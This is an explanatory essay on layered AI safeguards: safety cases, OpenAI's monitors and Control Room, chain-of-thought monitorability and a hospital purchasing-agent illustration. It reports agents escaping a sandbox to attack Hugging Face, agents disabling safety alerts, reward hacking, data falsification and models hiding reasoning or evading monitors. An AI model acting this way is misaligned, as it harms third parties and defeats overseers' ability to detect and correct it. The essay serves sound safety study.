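OpenAI paused access and used each safeguard to improve the others. It turned failures found by monitoring into new tests, and it trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When the company re-ran a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. This is encouraging, but it isn't a measurement of how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI gave no catch rate and rated the missed actions itself.

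In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute observes that AI capabilities have advanced faster than several practices for overseeing these systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Developers therefore need to argue for the safety of the research stage as well as of deployment.

### Safety cases

Such an argument is called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The hospital's safety case might start from the claim that the agent will not waste more than $140,000 before somebody notices. It would support that claim with the cap, the weekly review and the test results on the agent's goals, with evidence for each and an account of what happens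 if one fails. A sceptical board member could challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that the accountant never misses a Friday.

In late September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

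The guidelines closely follow the three aims, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them under the headings of alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, developers should clean the training tasks so that they don't reward hacking, penalise models that exploit a test environment, keep the graders from seeing the chain of thought, and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run. For containment, they should have partly trained versions of the model attack the enclosure to find gaps. For monitoring, they should run a live system that misses as little as possible, alerts a person on duty and can pause the run automatically, and they should store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

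The guidelines cover people as well as software. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

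*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI introduced in November. Researchers must link every job that uses agents to an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an instruction to stop a job, the model can produce output for that job for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails. The mechanism is separate from the code of individual jobs because researchers change that code too often for anyone to trust it with a critical protection.

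Anthropic had already committed to making a similar argument. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes its pledge to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The 2026 Risk Report described above makes this kind of argument.

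OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and set out what an argument should contain, while Anthropic's report contains such an argument and covers models already in use. METR was able to examine and criticise the report's misalignment section because Anthropic had written it down. OpenAI's guidelines are more specific about who can stop a training run, but they include research managers, who presumably also want the run to succeed. Making those with the veto answer for incidents gives them a reason to stop a run, though an outsider with the same power would have fewer reasons to let it continue.

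### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI published a report in August, and METR published its own investigation the same day. Metz and Stone summarise OpenAI's report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

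The fault in the agents' goals resembled reward hacking. OpenAI had given them broad hacking assignments but wanted them to attack software only inside the test. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Metz and Stone report that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be more persistent than many other models and to collaborate more with other agents. Both traits are useful in an assistant, but they do damage when the assistant doesn't stop at the limits of its task.

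Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour during these evaluations and had disabled the systems that normally review and block risky activity. An internal team had still noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the internet. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Isolation also failed. The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

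OpenAI expected the sandbox to hold, so it ran the test without its usual safeguards, and monitoring was missing when the sandbox failed. A hospital would make the same mistake if it let the pharmacist stop reading orders because it had a spending cap, and the cap then failed.

Advocates of combining the aims can fairly say that the incident did not test their view, since only one safeguard was fully in place. But it does show that, in practice, their view requires somebody to keep all the safeguards running in every experiment, even when a colleague has a good reason to turn some off.

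### What the new monitoring caught

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring on 29 October. Probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, and they flag freely because a false alarm does little harm at that stage. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds cause for concern, an investigating agent reads the whole transcript and decides whether a person should look at it. The system uses both the model's internals and its chain of thought, so a fault that leaves no trace in one may still show up in the other.

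OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This catches only about one in twenty of the probes' misses, but it lets the company estimate the total number of misses.

The company then replayed the recorded activity from July to see what the new system would have done. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the agents in that time, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

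This result probably overstates how well the system works. OpenAI built the new monitoring partly in response to the incident, so the replay tests the monitors on a problem their designers had already studied. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour in response to being watched, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI fell short on this in May. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

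An incident on 20 September is better evidence because it was real. A model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Isolation had failed again, but this time another safeguard detected the failure. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

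The harm a system can do in 18 minutes depends on its other limits. If the hospital's agent spreads its 500 orders evenly over an eight-hour day, it will place about 19 in 18 minutes, and the cap still applies to each order.

We can't tell from a single success how many escapes the monitors would miss. Outside testers have begun to study this. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found several vulnerabilities, as РБК-Украина reports in *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

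### Three layers and a shared cause

The earlier arithmetic for three independent layers of an enclosure also applies to the three aims. If the agent's goals, the pharmacist's checks and the payment limits each fail to prevent harm in 10% of dangerous situations, and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of them.

Now suppose that in 2% of dangerous situations some shared cause defeats all three safeguards at once. If c is the probability of the shared cause and m is the share that each safeguard misses otherwise, the total is

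c + (1 − c) × m³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

About 2.1% of dangerous situations would end in harm, or 21 in 1,000 instead of one. The shared cause accounts for 20 of those 21, so improving the safeguards separately would barely help.

| Assumption | Share ending in harm |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards that each miss 10% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a shared cause in 2% of cases | 2.1% |
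| Each safeguard now misses only 5% | 2.0% |
| A fourth safeguard that misses 10%, instead of better ones | 2.0% |
| The shared cause halved to 1%, instead of either | 1.1% |

The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any advanced model. But the pattern holds whenever the shared cause is much more likely than three independent failures at once, so a developer should spend a good deal of effort looking for shared causes.

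Bad data can cause a failure even when all three safeguards work. Suppose the hospital's catalogue lists a pack of insulin as ten pens when it holds one. The wards need 200 pens, so the agent orders 20 packs. Its goals are right, its reasoning faithfully shows 200 ÷ 10 = 20, and the order is far below the spending cap, but the wards receive only 20 pens.

Greater capability is the more worrying threat because it can weaken the evidence about a model's goals, the monitoring and the limits at the same time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that models get better at spotting artificial tests as they become more capable, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obvious to the next. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring also becomes harder as capability increases. A more capable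 model is also better at finding gaps in its confinement.

Test results can be much weaker evidence when a model can recognise the tests. Redwood Research points out that passing a test counts in a model's favour only if the test reliably catches bad models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has bad goals. If its tests catch 90% of such models and never flag a good one, a pass lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If the model can recognise the tests and they catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to about 8.2%.

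However, OpenAI found that models which reason a lot about how a test will judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use. So when models recognise a test, the results are not always too favourable and still have some value.

Safeguards can also fail together because they share parts. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a defending model and the model it defends against learned from similar data by similar methods, they may have the same blind spots. The failure of one safeguard can also weaken another directly. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents weakened an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, and that OpenAI has not been able to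 explain why satisfactorily. A human decision can also cause several safeguards to fail, as happened in July.

Several of OpenAI's newer measures make sense as attempts to break such links. Control Room can stop a job without depending on that job's code. Records that nobody can alter remain reliable even if an agent misbehaves. A manager with a veto can object when colleagues want to run an experiment with the monitors off.

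The calculation also shows the limits of combining safeguards. If the agent's goals in the example never prevent harm, only two safeguards remain. If those two fail independently, harm follows in 1% of dangerous situations instead of 0.1%. Such an agent would probably also create many more dangerous situations, and the percentages don't measure how often those arise. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises the company for pausing its long-running model and accepts monitoring as one layer of defence. But he rejects monitoring as a lasting answer for models that routinely ignore restrictions to finish a task, because he fears that developers will patch each incident without fixing the underlying problem.

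### Whether a guarantee is necessary

Yampolskiy objects more generally that people cannot fully explain, predict or control an advanced AI, a position he develops in several papers and in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). If he is right, no combination of the three aims can be complete.

He argues that an explanation of a very complex decision can be accurate or simple enough for a person to follow, but not both. He also argues by contradiction that a person cannot always predict what a much more intelligent system will decide. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent. On control, he imagines ordering a system to "Disobey!" Whatever the system does, it fails to follow the order, so no system can follow every order.

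All three arguments concern complete explanation, prediction or control, and the hospital can manage with much less. The pharmacist doesn't need to know every cause of an order if she can learn whether a rebate was one of them. She can't predict each of the agent's purchases, since she wouldn't need the agent if she could, but she can predict that they will total no more than $20,000 a day. Similarly, an amateur chess player can't foresee a grandmaster's moves but knows that the grandmaster won't move a bishop like a knight. Control doesn't have to cover the command "Disobey!", because nobody at the hospital has any reason to give it.

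Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy collected many such results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023) and sorted the theorems into five groups by mechanism. One group follows from logic, like the undecidability proof about harmful programs. The other four concern cases that an observer can't tell apart, limits on what anyone can infer from a finite number of observations, conflicts between desirable properties, and problems that would take too much computation. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific, or depend on unstated assumptions that limit their use. They concluded that the results from logic rule out a 100% guarantee of security.

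That conclusion is weaker than the claim that adequate safety is impossible. The stronger claim follows only if nothing short of a guarantee is adequate, and people don't apply that standard elsewhere. Airlines can't guarantee that an aircraft will land safely, and the hospital can't guarantee that a human buyer will never place a bad order. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. By that standard, the purchasing agent could be safe enough with a failure rate well above zero.

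The extra premise is more plausible for an AI that could permanently escape human control. Yampolskiy has compared controlling such a system forever to building a perpetual motion machine. A constant risk of 0.1% a year amounts to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. But the conclusion still depends on the risk staying constant. If people halved the annual risk every decade, the total risk would stay below 2% however long they continued.

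Showing that a risk is small is harder. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one order in a million, the hospital would need about three million representative orders without a failure. At 500 orders a day, that would take more than 16 years. Nobody can learn the rate of a catastrophe by waiting for failures, so the developer has to argue from the design of the safeguards. That argument would be wrong if the safeguards shared a cause of failure that the developer hadn't noticed. Yampolskiy's claims about explanation and prediction are more persuasive here than as proofs, because a developer who understands little about a system will also struggle to identify what its safeguards have in common.

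Altman and Brockman partly accept this. They propose that the industry limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the limit as safeguards improve. InfoCom reports that the requirements for crossing the first threshold would centre on whether developers can monitor their models. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

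## Whether training for good behaviour makes a system harder to understand

The limits Altman and Brockman propose depend on developers being able to monitor their models. Monitoring now relies heavily on the chain of thought, and training meant to improve a model's behaviour can change the chain of thought without changing the behaviour.

Suppose the purchasing agent's reasoning shows that it chose a brand for the supplier's rebate, so the developer adds a penalty in training whenever the reasoning mentions a rebate. Suppose also that the scoring of the orders themselves is faulty and gives the rebate brand 10 points and the cheaper equivalent only 8. With a penalty of 5, the totals are as follows.

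| What the agent does | Score for the order | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the rebate brand and mentions the rebate | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Buys the cheaper brand | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Buys the rebate brand without mentioning the rebate | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the agent towards buying for the rebate and leaving the rebate out of its reasoning. This happens only because the order score is wrong. If the cheaper brand earned 12 points, an agent could not raise its score by not mentioning the rebate. But developers can't count on a correct score, since they often read the agent's reasoning because they suspect the score has missed something.

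Training like this can improve the agent's behaviour and still leave the hospital worse off. Suppose that before the penalty, rebates determine 50 of the agent's 500 daily orders, and the agent mentions the rebate in its reasoning for 40 of them, so the pharmacist cancels those 40 and misses the other 10. After training, rebates determine only 25 orders a day, but the agent never mentions them, so the pharmacist finds nothing in the log to cancel. The agent places half as many bad orders, but the number that get through rises from 10 a day to 25.

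Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when training strongly penalised bad intentions in a model's reasoning, the model could keep misbehaving without revealing it in that reasoning. They suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", a loss of performance in exchange for keeping the reasoning readable.

### The appeal to preserve readable reasoning

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations took up the same concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They explain that the reasoning is worth protecting because it can still contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to cheat. This is possible because the usual training of a reasoning model does not score the chain of thought directly, and the reasoning affects the score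 only by helping the model reach a good answer.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between a model that has to write out its reasoning and one that merely tends to. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A calculation with more steps than that has to go through the written text, which works as the model's memory. So the model must write out some of its reasoning on hard tasks, but on easy tasks it does so only out of a tendency that training can change.

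Penalising a model's written reasoning is the most direct way to make it less useful for understanding the model, but training can also do this indirectly. The same network usually writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training it to write pleasing answers may make its reasoning more pleasing too. If human raters can see the reasoning, their opinion of it may affect how they rate the answer. Long training on outcomes alone could also make the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because nothing in the score rewards readability.

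"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure how monitorable a model's reasoning is, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It accepts that a developer might still choose to supervise the reasoning if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable.

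That exception matters because a developer who refused on principle to train any reasoning would have to give up deliberative alignment, the method behind the large fall in covert action that Apollo Research measured. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* explains that the method trains a model on example reasoning as well as answers. But nobody has shown that imitating good examples does as much damage as rewarding reasoning that looks good.

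The tax can also take the form of extra computing time. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again found that monitors generally do better when models write longer chains of thought. If the hospital's agent wrote 600 extra tokens (words or parts of words) for each of its 500 daily orders, it would write 300,000 extra tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the hospital would pay $3 a day, a small cost for a record the pharmacist can use. A developer whose models answer billions of requests would pay far more, and customers who only want a quick answer would have to wait longer.

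### Making answers easy to check

In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training a model on human feedback could make its wrong answers more convincing to the people checking them without making it right more often.

A few months earlier, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

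Their remedy was to train the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller one called the verifier. The prover plays two roles. When it is "helpful", it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and when it is "sneaky", it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts anyway. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier to tell right from wrong using solutions from earlier rounds, and then train the prover against it. They wanted to approach two conditions:

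- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write.

The prover's reward depends on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V is above zero, the reward is V for a solution that fits the prover's role and −V for one that doesn't. Otherwise, the reward is −1. When V is 2, for example, a helpful prover gets 2 for a correct solution and −2 for a wrong one. When V is zero or below, it gets −1 even for a correct solution.

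After several rounds, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover solved substantially more problems than the original. But it solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method was also sensitive to the size of the verifier, measured by the computation used to train it. It worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow.

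The method needs problems with known answers. A hospital could use it to train demand forecasts, since the wards eventually find out how much blood thinner they needed. It would be harder to use for choosing between suppliers, where nobody may ever establish the right answer. An explanation can also help someone check an answer without showing how the agent reached it. The pharmacist might use a neat calculation to confirm that forty boxes is the right quantity, even though that calculation played no part in the agent's choice.

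Kirchner and colleagues suggested that developers could reduce the legibility tax by separating a model's reasoning from the proof it presents. Later reasoning models work roughly this way. They reason at length and then give a separate answer, so a developer can train the answer to be clear and leave the reasoning alone. Researchers next asked whether the reasoning then stays informative.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

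OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to consistently keep graders from seeing models' reasoning. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its grader models had been able to read the chains of thought they were meant to ignore. It found the error when it built a system to search past training runs for such cases. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

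The disclosure was awkward for Redwood Research too, because its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this error.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. Seeing the reasoning did not measurably change the graders' scores, and the company's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no difference in the monitorability score, though it did not repeat this expensive check for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately let graders see the reasoning, and the properties it tracked did not change substantially. All but one of those experiments exposed more samples to this pressure than the training of any released model had.

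Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about effects too small or too rare for these checks to detect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so OpenAI's comparison could have missed the effect if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of a grader's scores.

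In a very large training run, 1% may be a lot. The review estimates that training for GPT-5.4 Thinking might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them went to the affected grader, and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, then

0.01 × 0.015 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1,500,000,000

so about 1.5 billion tokens of training would have carried some pressure on the reasoning. The review points out that this could exceed the whole amount of training in almost any published experiment on the subject.

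The worst case it considers is a model that occasionally mentioned a dangerous goal in its reasoning and learned to stop mentioning it. The monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would be the same. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at around 3%. A monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, but the developer would have lost an early sign that the goal existed.

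The incident is fairly good evidence that a little exposure does not ruin a model's reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of deliberate, sustained pressure, as in the rebate example. Redwood Research also warns against overstating the importance of accidental grading, because training on answers alone can affect the reasoning too and may well matter more.

In another experiment, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned reward hacking despite instructions not to. Only one run included the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In that run, the model's reasoning did not match what it went on to do, while in the other run the reasoning was faithful. Developers don't add this penalty to make reasoning look better, so any effect it had on the reasoning was indirect. Two runs are too few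 to establish a rule, but the result is a reason to doubt that hiding the reasoning from graders is enough to keep it faithful.

### Whether models can alter their reasoning

A model can conceal something in its reasoning only if it has some control over what it writes there. In March 2026, OpenAI published a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary exam or programming problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes the test as an early warning, since reasoning is more trustworthy as evidence when a model has little control over it.

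OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and none of the leading ones followed the instructions more than 15.4% of the time. The lowest score was 0.1%. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they were failing, but continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In one small open model, the score dropped more than tenfold during training.

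This was reassuring for anyone worried that more training must make reasoning less reliable, but the test has a limit. A model that can't write in lowercase might still be able to leave out the word "rebate". OpenAI acknowledged that the test measured obedience to instructions, not the behaviour of a model with a bad goal of its own. The company also said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

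Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported much higher scores on the same kind of test. Because long chains of thought are harder to control, the company compared only chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

| Model | Share of chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In Astra, control also rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of what OpenAI had seen in March. The company is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that graders did not score the reasoning to any significant extent, and it found that the rise coincided with an improved ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning.

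That link would make sense. Someone who needs paper to do a long sum has to write out the working, but someone who can do it in her head can write anything. If this is what happened in Astra, greater ability is weakening the evidence, and training for good behaviour may have little to do with it.

### Better behaviour and less readable reasoning in one model

Astra is the clearest recent case in which measured alignment and explainability moved in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never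 did.

Yet OpenAI also found that a monitor could learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at greater length, but it remained in a few kinds of test. In these, something the testers had added to the task changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared unrelated to the addition. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

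The losses have limits. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need extended written reasoning should still leave a visible trace. Monitors that saw only its actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor. Part of this improvement was luck, because Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden action in one of the tests. But in two kinds of test, Astra also disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them. A pharmacist who reads only the agent's closing summary might therefore find it more informative than before, even though the agent wrote out less of its reasoning.

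A drop in monitorability also makes evidence of better behaviour harder to interpret. If two models each commit 100 serious violations, but monitors catch 90 of the older model's and only 45 of the newer one's, the number of flags halves although the behaviour is the same. The fall in Astra's monitorability was probably not large enough to explain all of its improvement, and the test based on Hugging Face counted what the model did rather than what it wrote. Still, a developer needs to know how many violations the monitors miss for each model to compare flag counts fairly.

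Outside tests gave mixed results. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo did not regard the low falsification rate as substantial evidence either way. In simulated security exercises run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

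Astra doesn't show that alignment training caused the loss, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It changed the training data and grading to improve the model's behaviour, but it also made the model more capable and changed its architecture. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass its internal state through the same layers more than once before writing the next piece of text. In principle, a model with 100 layers that ran through them four times could do 400 steps of unwritten computation instead of 100.

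OpenAI says it is quite confident that the new architecture does not account for the rise in control. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubts about a similar claim, that the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to the architecture. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't train the same model with the older architecture.

Several safety researchers were more worried about what other companies would do. They feared that OpenAI's choice would make such designs normal and that later designs would hide every step of the reasoning (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

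However, a new design does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing strictly from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as the corresponding left-to-right model, even though its chains of thought were shorter. This may be because its reasoning passes from one block to the next as written text. The researchers still suspect that some of its reasoning within a block is not transparent.

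### Shorthand between agents

Agents that work together also write to one another, and readable messages can use many tokens. Suppose the hospital has one agent that forecasts demand and another that places orders. The first could write, "Order forty boxes of blood thinner by Friday, because the operating schedule is full and stock covers five days." After the agents have trained together for a long time, a code such as "BT40-F-2" might replace this message. If the sentence takes 25 tokens and the code takes 5, the code uses 80% fewer tokens.

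If training rewards the two agents for good orders and low cost, it will favour the code whether or not the pharmacist can read it. She might learn what "BT40" means but not notice that "2" has come to stand for the supplier with the larger rebate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication that drifts until people can't read it among the failures that can arise when agents interact.

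The hospital could limit the drift by requiring a fixed form with named fields for the drug, quantity, deadline and reason. The form would be nearly as short as the code, and the pharmacist could read it. It would suit routine orders better than unexpected problems, where the useful information may not fit any field. If two hospitals' agents negotiated with each other, neither hospital could impose a form on its own.

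### How reading the reasoning improves training

Explanation can also help alignment, and so far this benefit may outweigh the conflict between the two. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit a flaw in their training, their reasoning often mentions it. If a developer reads that the purchasing agent writes long justifications "because the grader likes them", the developer has found a fault in the grader that might never be visible from the orders alone. Reasoning can also show that a model failed a test because of a software bug, or passed it because it had seen the questions before.

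The developer can remove the fault by repairing the grader, so that the agent is no longer rewarded for padding its justifications. Penalising the sentence instead removes the evidence and may leave the fault in place.

Repairs can still put some pressure on the reasoning over time. Suppose a training programme has 100 faults, and the developer fixes the 80 that the reasoning reveals. The next model can learn only from the 20 that it didn't reveal, so that model's reasoning may look cleaner than it should. Korbak and colleagues describe this as an evolutionary pressure across training runs. But removing 80 of the 100 faults is a real improvement. In the rebate example, the penalty removed only half of the bad orders and hid the rest.

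### Testing the compromises

Most developers who want both good behaviour and readable reasoning start by hiding the reasoning from graders. The accidental exposures show that they need software to enforce this, because people make mistakes in complicated training systems. Hiding the reasoning prevents the most obvious damage, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays useful, which is the harder problem. Astra's reasoning became less informative even with apparently little direct grading.

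A stronger measure is to train the reasoning and the answer separately, but one network usually produces both, so training the answer can also change the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues saw a possible sign of this kind of interference when their helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared a network with the sneaky one. A developer could instead use one network to reason and a second to turn the result into an answer for the user. Training the second to write pleasing answers would then leave the first unchanged. Two networks would cost more to run, and the answer might lose details from the reasoning. Using two also wouldn't help if the first network became able to reason without writing its steps down.

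Monitoring a model's internal activity avoids dependence on the text of its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong commentary, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. OpenAI, which had already named methods based on internal activity as a possible alternative, has since added probes of that activity to its monitoring. But a probe that helps to set the training score is open to the same objection as a grader that reads the reasoning. Training would favour activity that the probe doesn't flag, whether or not the behaviour had improved. A developer would have to keep some probes out of training and use them only to check the result.

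All of these measures require developers not to train on some of the best information they have about a model's faults. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it has not specified, without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### A measurement that would settle the question

To test whether training for good behaviour makes a model harder to understand, researchers could train three copies of the same model with the same data and amount of computation. The first would learn only to do its tasks well. The second would also learn to behave well, from graders that see only its actions and answers. The third would get the same behaviour training, but from graders that also read its reasoning. Comparing the first two would show the effect of the behaviour training, and comparing the last two would show the added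 effect of grading the reasoning.

The researchers could plant rebate offers, much as Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints, and see which orders change. They could then combine two rates:

monitorability = (share of rebate-driven orders flagged) × (share of honest orders cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the rebate-driven orders and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The researchers would have to compare chains of thought of similar length, as OpenAI did with Astra. They would also have to report the unadjusted result, because a model that writes less is harder to monitor in practice.

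A simpler check could give an earlier warning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. The check would detect reasoning that is becoming garbled or incomplete, but not a clear but false account.

Researchers should also repeat the experiment at several levels of pressure to see how quickly monitorability falls as pressure rises, and whether some level is too low to matter. Redwood Research suggests measuring pressure by how much a grader's scores change when it can see the reasoning, relative to how much scores vary overall in training.

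Rare admissions would be the hardest to measure. If a model mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of its transcripts, and training cuts this to 0.05%, researchers would need about 47,000 transcripts from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Collecting them would cost little compared with training a leading model three times. Training smaller models would cost less, but one pattern that held in smaller and earlier models has already reversed in Astra, so only a developer with a frontier model could answer the question for frontier models.

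## Whether explanations weaken confinement

Explanations can weaken confinement because the confined system writes them for the person who controls it. The purchasing agent's explanation of its reasoning is useful only if somebody reads it, and the pharmacist who reads it can also raise the agent's spending cap. Explanations are also long, whereas people who confine a system try to keep its outputs few and simple so that they can check each one in advance.

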